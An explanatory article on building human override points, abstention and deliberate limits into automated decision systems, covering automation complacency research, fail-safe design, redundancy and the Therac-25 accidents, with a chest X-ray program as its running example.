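# Human override and deliberate limits as safeguards in automated decisions

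## What does it mean to build a limit or a human override into an automated decision?

An automated decision system is a machine or program that recommends, makes or carries out decisions a person would otherwise make. Examples include aircraft autopilots and programs that score loan applications, check welfare claims or read X-rays. Some learn from data, while others follow rules a programmer wrote. Organisations that use these systems often keep a person nearby to correct mistakes. But people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, so they are least ready when it fails. One response is to build limits and points of human control into the system before it goes into use.

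A program that reads chest X-rays shows what building in a limit or an override can involve. Up to 80% of a day's chest X-rays in primary care show nothing wrong, according to *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, an article by Oxipit, a company that sells software for reading them. A hospital could use the same program in at least five ways.

### One program, five designs

The simplest design lets the program decide alone. It reads the scan, writes the report and files it without a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) looking at the scan. ChestLink, Oxipit's program, comes close to this for scans that look normal. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that ChestLink received its CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, in March 2022. Radiologists still dispute whether software should read chest X-rays unaided. In February 2026, the Radiological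 Society of North America described a comparison of four generative AI models. Rates of acceptable output ranged from 28% to 67% across the models, and hallucination rates ranged from 5% to 55%.

Alternatively, the program decides but a radiologist can overrule it. An override happens when a person replaces, stops or reverses the system's decision. An override point is a fixed place in the process where a person can or must confirm, change or stop the decision. A hospital creates one if, for instance, it decides beforehand to hold every report until a radiologist signs it. Whether the person "can" or "must" act makes a large difference in practice, because a compulsory signature takes the radiologist time on every scan, while an optional "reject" button takes none until someone presses it, and perhaps nobody will.

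A real override also requires more than a button. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers at Polish job centres into three categories of support. Advisers had a means of intervening, since the rules allowed them to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

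In a third design, the program passes uncertain scans to a radiologist. This is called abstention, and it means that the system leaves a case to a person or a safe default instead of deciding it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods. In a common one, the program scores each possible answer and gives none if the highest score falls below a threshold. The share of cases it still decides is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to reduce errors among those cases. ChestLink decides some scans alone and abstains on others. According to Oxipit, it leaves a scan to the hospital's radiologist at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality.

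The hospital, or a regulator, can also restrict the program to a narrower task than it could perform. With a deliberate limit like this, designers make the system leave to people something it could do, or do more often. US rules for triage software, which moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, come close to requiring such a limit. The regulation, as reprinted by FindLaw, defines the software as notifying clinicians that a scan needs review without marking any particular spot on it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, says this class of software provides nothing from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. According to a summary published by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, one such program analyses suspicious regions of the breast in mammograms but gives the radiologist only a flag on the whole examination. Presumably the software could show which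 region set off the flag, but the radiologist has to find it.

A deliberate limit stops a system from doing something it can do competently, or probably can. Operating limits are different. They are the stated conditions under which the makers designed and tested the system to work. For example, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage checks adult chest X-rays for two findings, fluid around the lung and air that has escaped into the space around it, according to its summary on Innolitics. Children's X-rays and broken ribs are outside its operating limits, and the maker does not claim that the system can assess them.

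In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage a task by itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Their example is the early Mars rovers, which could act more independently than NASA allowed. Because a mistake would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers directed them instead. Bradshaw and his co-authors call this under-reliance and consider it an error, the opposite of giving a machine freedom in a situation beyond its abilities. Anyone who proposes a deliberate limit therefore needs to explain its benefit, since by definition it leaves useful capacity unused.

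The fifth design tests the radiologist and doesn't change what the program is allowed to do. The hospital occasionally mixes in an X-ray that no patient is waiting on and whose correct reading it already knows. It may attach a wrong reading from the program, and it records whether the radiologist reads the X-ray correctly.

### Declared limits and unknown blind spots

A safeguard works only if something triggers it. If a hospital knows that a program's makers tested it only on adults, it can write a rule that sends every scan of a child straight to a radiologist. But suppose the program misses small pockets of escaped air in images from one model of portable X-ray machine, and nobody has noticed, so no rule covers that machine. The program's score for "normal" is as high as usual, so the threshold for abstention doesn't catch these images, and the radiologist has no reason to look at them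 more closely than any others. This is an unknown blind spot, a kind of case the system gets wrong without its designers or users knowing. It has the same effect on the patient as a declared limit that everyone ignores, but people can act on a declared limit because they have been told about it.

The EDPS paper adds that knowing a system's limits is not enough. It calls for guardrails that stop the system or change what it does in conditions it cannot handle. A system will not hand over unusual cases unless someone has built a mechanism for it, even when it computes that its uncertainty is high, though designers sometimes assume otherwise. In the paper's example of a welfare program, the system should alert a caseworker when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and someone has to program that alert.

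A program can detect some unfamiliar cases without anyone listing them first. Research on abstention separates two grounds for declining a case, both defined in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Ambiguity rejection applies when a case is familiar but the right answer is unclear, as with a faint shadow that could be a rib or a tumour. Novelty rejection applies when the program had little or no training data on similar cases. A check for novelty might well catch images from the portable machine, if they look different enough from the training images. It will not catch an ordinary-looking scan that the program has learned to misread, so some unknown blind spots remain.

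Testing shrinks the blind spot further. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial program at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service in a silent trial, in which the software processes real scans but its output isn't used in patient care. They then analyzed the failures. When such an analysis reveals a pattern, the hospital can write a rule about it, turning that part of the blind spot into a limit it can declare.

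### Restraint, abstention and planted failure

The suggestion that designers should "build in a blind spot" can mean three things, although a gap they leave knowingly is not strictly a blind spot. The first is restraint, where the system does not perform a whole type of task, as when triage software does not mark locations. The second is abstention, where the system takes on the task but declines particular cases. The third is planted failure, where somebody deliberately makes the system wrong or unavailable so that people have to notice and cope.

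Each of these proposals needs its own evidence. The case for restraint depends on whether radiologists who receive a bare flag find more disease, or keep their skills longer, than radiologists whose software also circles the suspect spot. The case for abstention depends on whether the program's low scores fall on the scans it would have got wrong, and whether radiologists do any better on those scans, which are likely to be the hard ones. Planted failures need proof that radiologists who learn to catch fake errors also catch more real ones, along with some assurance that a fake reading never ends up in a patient's file.

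### Where in the process, and when

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the X-ray program, gathering information means fetching the image and the patient's earlier scans, and analysis means finding a shadow and estimating how likely it is to be disease. Choosing an action means either declaring the scan normal or recommending a further examination, and carrying it out means sending the report or booking the appointment. Triage software automates most of the analysis, but it chooses only the order of the queue.

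The stages matter because a person who controls the choice may still depend on automation earlier on. A radiologist who signs every report, for example, still depends on software if it selects which old scans to display. The EDPS paper explains that decision-support systems in general base their recommendations on a series of intermediate steps that the person at the end seldom sees. It adds that if that person accepts a recommendation mainly because it came from the system, the process amounts to an automated one.

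When a person can intervene is a separate choice. With approval before the decision, no report goes out until the radiologist signs it, so a distracted radiologist causes a delay. With a veto during the process, the report goes out after a set time, such as an hour, unless the radiologist stops it, so a distracted radiologist lets it through. With an appeal afterwards, the patient already has the report, and a person steps in only if somebody complains or asks for a second reading.

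Appeal also cannot undo permanent harm. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems in regulated settings, points out that designers can choose whether a person must approve an action, but whether it can be undone depends on the action itself. The hospital can withdraw and replace a mistaken report, but it cannot restore a lung that a surgeon removed because of it. When the harm is permanent, an appeal may bring compensation or a better rule for the next patient, but protection from the harm has to come from approval or veto.

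### The quarrel over numbered levels

Engineers often reduce all this to a number. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale of automation in 1978, and SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Such numbers are quick to communicate, but critics think they lead to bad design, partly because one machine does several things at once, each with its own division of labour. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on airlines that had written rigid levels into their cockpit policies. Several airlines dropped the levels after some experience. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that a single scale cannot rank.

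Another complaint is that the levels describe what the machine does and leave the person whatever remains. At SAE's level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does the rest of the driving, which includes watching the automation and taking over at once when necessary. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object that level 2 assumes a driver can do these tasks, although engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up monitoring for long. A single scale also suggests that more automation must mean less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, treats the two as separate dimensions, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates his view that designers should often aim for a high degree of both. The X-ray program, for example, could analyse every scan in full and still let the radiologist reject any reading.

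Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan has explained he never meant the levels as a prescription for design. Researchers still propose numbered schemes, however. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, but they define each level by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This partly answers the complaint about leftovers, because it specifies what the person is there to do. A designer still cannot tell from a level's number at which stage to put an override point, or whether silence should count as consent.

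### Names for what goes wrong

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants, as when a radiologist accepts a "normal" reading of a child's X-ray from a program tested only on adults. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a collapsed lung that the program also missed but that the radiologist would have seen when reading alone. A commission error is following wrong advice from the system, such as trying to drain fluid from a patient's chest because the program reported fluid that was not there.

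A design can guard against one of these errors but not the other. Triage software that marks no location cannot direct the radiologist to the wrong part of the image, but a scan it fails to flag may still wait at the bottom of the queue.

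## Why do people stop checking a system that is nearly always right?

A person who supervises an automated system must notice when it goes wrong and then take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes people worse at both. She wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. Her paper reports no experiment of its own, but later researchers have tested several parts of its argument.

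### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument starts with a designer who considers operators slow and unreliable, and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tend to involve rare and difficult situations.

Taking over from an automated system requires physical skills that fade without practice, and automation removes that practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when they take over, which is normally when something has already gone wrong. If the process then behaves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or a clumsy correction caused the trouble.

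Knowledge fades in much the same way. People remember best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by experimenting with it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work under manual control, and that their successors would never have those skills. A trainee radiologist who has always read scans with the X-ray program's help is in the same position as those successors, unlike a colleague who trained before the program arrived.

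A person taking over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 or 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour before their attention fails. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

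Her hardest objection is that the operator may have no good way to check the computer's decisions. A plant installs a computer because it makes some decisions faster or better than the operator. The operator cannot repeat its calculations as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make a decision, it is not clear why that judgement should be good enough to approve one. How much this matters depends on the task. A radiologist can check an X-ray program by reading the same image, but a bank employee supervising a program that screens millions of payments cannot repeat its work this way.

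Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators of less reliable systems get practice from frequent alarms. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She advised against making the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

### When checking less makes sense

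Checking less can be a reasonable choice for an operator, because checking takes time that could go to other work. Suppose a radiologist needs two minutes to reread a scan that the program has called normal. If the program is wrong about one such scan in 20, there is one error to find for every 40 minutes of rereading. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, there is one for every 33 hours or more. The radiologist could use that time to read many scans that the program had marked as doubtful.

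A check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c. Here p is the chance that the system is wrong in this case, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the harm the error would do, and c is the time and effort of checking, in the same units as L. As a system improves, p falls, so fewer checks are worth making. The chance of catching an error, d, probably falls too, because people look less carefully for errors they rarely find. Checking everything can cancel the benefit of the machine. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

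Users know at best the system's average error rate, not p, the chance of an error in the case at hand. In an unknown blind spot, such as scans from one model of portable X-ray machine, p may be far above the average, and a radiologist who goes by the average will check too little. Radiologists also have a conflict of interest. They have to do the checking, while patients bear most of the harm from an error, so the amount of checking that suits a busy radiologist may be too little for the patients.

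Even a system's average reliability is hard to learn from experience. If a system makes one error in 100 cases, a user who would notice every error still has about a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). That user could reasonably conclude that the system is better than it is. Reliability may also change without warning, which Tan et al. call silent reliability degradation. They point out that operators have to infer it from sparse and partly random errors while working. Someone who has mostly stopped checking will see even fewer of those errors. People who use language models face a similar problem, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

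*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that an aid's failures had a stronger effect on users than its successes. How much people rely on a system may therefore depend a good deal on whether they happened to catch one of its mistakes.

### Where the attention goes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability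 were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine varied.

The researchers also tried giving people the monitoring task alone. Detection was then very efficient, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that people in the main experiment could watch the system but gave their attention to the steering and the fuel. The result is consistent with what Bainbridge wrote about vigilance, since a session lasted no longer than the half hour for which she thought people could sustain it.

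The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, though people often cite it as evidence that highly reliable machines make their users careless. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that missed malfunctions at a steady, high rate. Participants may have stopped checking because the routine gave them no reason to change their opinion of it, good or bad. If so, a system that is nearly always right is an important special case, because its users hardly ever get such a reason.

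Manzey and his co-authors had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Students could verify most diagnoses by opening between two and four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the clicks showed which readings each student had checked.

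Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments of this kind by their group. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of the people who made these commission errors had not opened the readings they needed. Few of those who had checked everything necessary followed the wrong diagnosis. The two rates are too far apart to support a typical rate of over-reliance, even for one kind of task in one laboratory.

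People in the 2012 experiments also made errors after opening the readings. Some apparently saw that the readings contradicted the aid and sided with the aid anyway, while others did not take in what they had opened. A designer can make checks harder to skip, for instance by requiring a radiologist to open every image before signing the report. But that requirement doesn't help if the radiologist looks at the image without really reading it, much like the operators who copied down numbers in the control rooms Bainbridge described.

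Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. That may not be true of every kind of training. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked, so practice with planted failures might prevent the bias even though instructions do not.

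### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people check less when a machine does more of the work, then the machine's failures should do more damage as it takes over more of a task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does, and "lumberjack" refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder. The paper's main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others on the team, which statistically pooled 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

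The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, giving conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one had better performance, minus the number in which it had worse performance, divided by the total number of pairs. It is +1 if every increase in automation improved performance and −1 if every increase made it worse. The overall figures are averages across experiments.

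| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and what it is about to do. Five experiments found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The average result is only just statistically significant. The benefit of automation while it works is much better established. Because the method uses ranks, none of the figures measures the size of an effect, and a small but significant loss after a breakdown counts as much as a disastrous one.

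The researchers also looked for a point at which performance after a breakdown worsens sharply. Six of the experiments compared aids that only analyse information with aids that also choose an action. Among these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who have to choose an action themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when they suddenly have to do the task alone. If so, it matters a great deal whether the X-ray program only reports a shadow or also recommends a biopsy.

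The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is weaker than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. One of them, the 2012 space capsule study, compared three aids. The simplest gave a diagnosis, the next added a list of actions, and the most automated carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed it. Participants had trouble after a breakdown when they had used the most automated aid, which suggests that the harm may come from automating a step after the choice of action.

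In the same study, people relied too much on the aid whatever its degree of automation. A lower degree may therefore help when an aid breaks down but not when it gives bad advice. Other experiments found that the degree does matter when the advice is bad. Manzey and colleagues describe work by Sarter and Schroeder with airline pilots who had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations. In an experiment by Lorenz and others, however, people whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses, though differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret.

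### The objection from the control room

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, doubted in 2018 that any of this applies to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people who weren't students, and one of those used military staff on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Students with a few hours of training may lose track of an unfamiliar task in ways that a controller with years of experience does not.

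In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

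Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim about what happens when an automated aid itself stops or gives wrong advice. The aid in the experiment guided the crews through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. In the failures the crews faced, a valve in the plant did not close, but the aid kept working. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve.

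The measure of situation awareness was also open to question. It was based on how important operators thought various readings were, and someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed real differences. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when something goes wrong. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more detached from the process when more of it was automated. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

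The point about the valve seems to rule out reading the nuclear study as a refutation, because an experiment in which the aid never fails cannot show how people cope when it does. But the meta-analysis is still limited. Wickens and his co-authors accept that studies of real operators were lacking, and they call the question open for complex workplaces. The evidence that people struggle after a breakdown comes mostly from students doing simulated tasks. The better evidence on experts concerns wrong advice, and the pilots who followed bad recommendations about ice are a fairly clear example.

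### Losing the skill itself

Laboratory experiments last hours or days, too short to show the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious spots during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who had become used to this software did without it.

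The study used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced the software at the end of 2021. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be slight or very large. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI.

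If the software caused this, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unassisted examinations. But the study did not randomly assign which centres got the software. It compared results before and after the software was introduced, which leaves other explanations open. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without AI. That makes it less likely that doctors reserved the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, but it does not make patients from different seasons comparable.

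The same outlet reports that detection rates fell more at centres where they were higher at the start. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. But chance would produce a similar pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months by luck will tend to do worse in the next three.

It is also uncertain whether the doctors lost skill. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marker and searched less actively when it was absent. That would be a change of habit, which is perhaps easier to reverse. The study measured what the doctors found, which is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

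Other evidence is sparse and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI and found only this study, which it treats as an early signal. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls that research reassuring. Software that points out adenomas a doctor would have missed could teach the doctor to see them.

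How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. One scientist told the Science Media Centre, which collects expert reactions to new research, that AI still finds more cancers overall, so some people will ask why it matters if doctors put in less effort. Patients may well be better off if the software is always running, but they are worse off when it is unavailable or when it misses an adenoma and the doctor has stopped searching.

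## How do engineers make systems fail safely, and when does redundancy help?

Fail-safe design ensures that a fault leaves the system in a harmless state. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, so the system keeps working if one fails. A person who checks an automated decision is, in effect, a redundant component, and can fall short in the same ways as other redundant components.

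### Designs that stop when something breaks

On most trains, a compressor on the locomotive sends air through a pipe to a tank in each carriage. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve in each carriage lets air from the tank apply the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the air escapes and every carriage brakes to a stop. In George Westinghouse's first air brake, by contrast, pressure in the pipe applied the brakes, so a burst hose disabled them.

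Railway signals are designed to turn red if their circuit fails. A weak current through the rails holds a relay closed, which keeps the signal at clear. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A dead battery or a broken wire has the same effect. The dead man's handle extends the idea to the driver, since letting go of it cuts the power and applies the brakes. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If the current fails, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction.

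These designs all need a safe state to fall back on and a correct guess about how the parts will fail. A driver who collapses onto the dead man's handle may keep it pressed down, so many trains also require the driver to respond to a regular signal. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) describes a Boeing 777 that pitched upwards by itself after leaving Perth in 2005. Its designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would give an output of zero volts, but this one gave a high voltage, which the computer misinterpreted.

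Fail-safe design deals much better with breakdowns than with mistakes. For the X-ray program, a fail-safe design would send every scan to a radiologist unless the program delivered a finished report, so a crashed server would cause only a delay. But if the program wrongly read a scan as "normal", it would still deliver a report, and the scan would not be sent to a radiologist.

### When stopping is dangerous

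An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely the way a train can at a red signal, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, which means that they keep working after a fault. Even a nuclear reactor is only partly fail-safe, because radioactive decay goes on producing heat after the control rods have dropped. The cooling system therefore has to keep running.

An aircraft may have some systems that can shut down safely and others that must keep working. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs control the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can land without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around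 Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Two programs are enough in both cases because a safe fallback exists. They would not be enough for controls the aircraft cannot do without, because a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Engineers call each complete copy of a safety system a channel. Suppose one channel fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If a second channel is equally reliable and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

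Suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. The chance of that shared failure is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million occasions, so they add little to the risk. The pair is therefore about 100 times more likely to fail than the simple calculation suggests, though still ten times less likely to fail than one channel. A third channel with the same weakness would reduce the risk very little. The 10% is illustrative, but the conclusion holds for any share that isn't tiny.

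If channels can give wrong answers as well as go silent, the designer needs a way to choose between their answers. In 1956, John von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several machines and accepting the majority's answer. If three machines are each wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million when p is one in 1,000. This formula assumes that the machines' errors are independent. Voting helps only if p is below one half, because machines that are usually wrong produce a wrong majority even more often.

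Voting also reduces false alarms. If either of two channels can shut down a reactor, and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 occasions, the reactor stops needlessly about once in 500. If two out of three channels must agree, needless shutdowns fall to about three in a million, provided the false alarms are independent. Similarly, if either of two people reviewing an automated decision can reject it, they should catch more errors but will also reject more correct decisions.

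A component has to compare the answers from the redundant channels and pick one, and a fault in that component can defeat all the channels. Duplicating it would require another component to choose between the copies. Downer explains that engineers hope to keep the comparing component simple enough to be very reliable, but it tends to become complicated.

Downer argues more broadly that redundancy lets engineers claim reliability they could never observe. The US aviation regulator asks for no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, for each safety-critical element of an airliner. Engineers get such numbers by multiplying the failure rates of separate channels, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence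 at that level for software.

### Why channels fail together

In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. Airlines had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 exploded and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer and its identical backup both shut down because of a number too large for them to handle. Downer also describes a Lockheed airliner on which several engines began to fail after the same maintenance staff had worked on all three and left the seals out of their oil lines.

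Extra channels can also add dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the lower risk of losing every engine.

Designers try to avoid shared weaknesses by building each channel differently. In N-version programming, the software form of this approach, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system chooses an output by vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing an acceptance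 test of 200 cases, each program ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. Based on the paper's statistics, if the failures had been independent, more than one program should have failed in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from the two universities often failed together, so studying in different places did not prevent shared errors.

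Voting between programs would have removed most of the failures in this experiment, but it would have left far more than the theory predicted. A program picked at random from the 27 failed in about 700 of the million cases. For three programs picked at random, the failure counts imply that two or more would fail together in about 37 cases, compared with about one if the programs failed independently. People often cite the experiment as proof that voting doesn't work, a reading that Knight and Leveson explicitly rejected.

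The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misrepresenting it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that minor changes to how programmers work would do little to reduce the shared faults.

The question of whether redundant programs improve reliability has come up again because language models can write extra versions with little effort. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Because programs from a single model all come from the same training, they seem likely to share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students.

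### What Therac-25 lost with its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it would hit the patient directly. Earlier machines had hardware interlocks, physical devices that blocked the beam when the parts were in the wrong position. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, removed the interlocks and moved most of the safety checks into software.

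*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. One of the software faults appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly. The software of an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but that machine's interlocks blew a fuse and nobody was hurt.

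The interlock had protected patients, but it had also made the software look safer than it was. A human checker could have the same effect. Suppose a hospital uses the X-ray program for two years with a radiologist signing every report, and no patient comes to harm. The hospital cannot conclude that the program would be safe without the radiologist, because the radiologist may have been correcting its errors. It would need to know how often the program made errors, including those the radiologist corrected.

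Operators were present at the accidents but could not prevent them. In Texas in 1986, the machine paused and displayed a dose that was too low. The operator, who was used to such pauses and whose information came from the machine that had failed, pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose.

AECL later added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner call it an independent safety mechanism because it protects against software errors as well as hardware failures. This independence is easy to lose. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

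### A simple controller that takes over

An interlock can only block an action. In a more elaborate design, a complex controller runs the system and a simple one is ready to take over. The simple controller performs worse, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly and show that it keeps the system safe under stated assumptions. A monitor checks how close the system is to danger and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture or, in aviation, run-time assurance.

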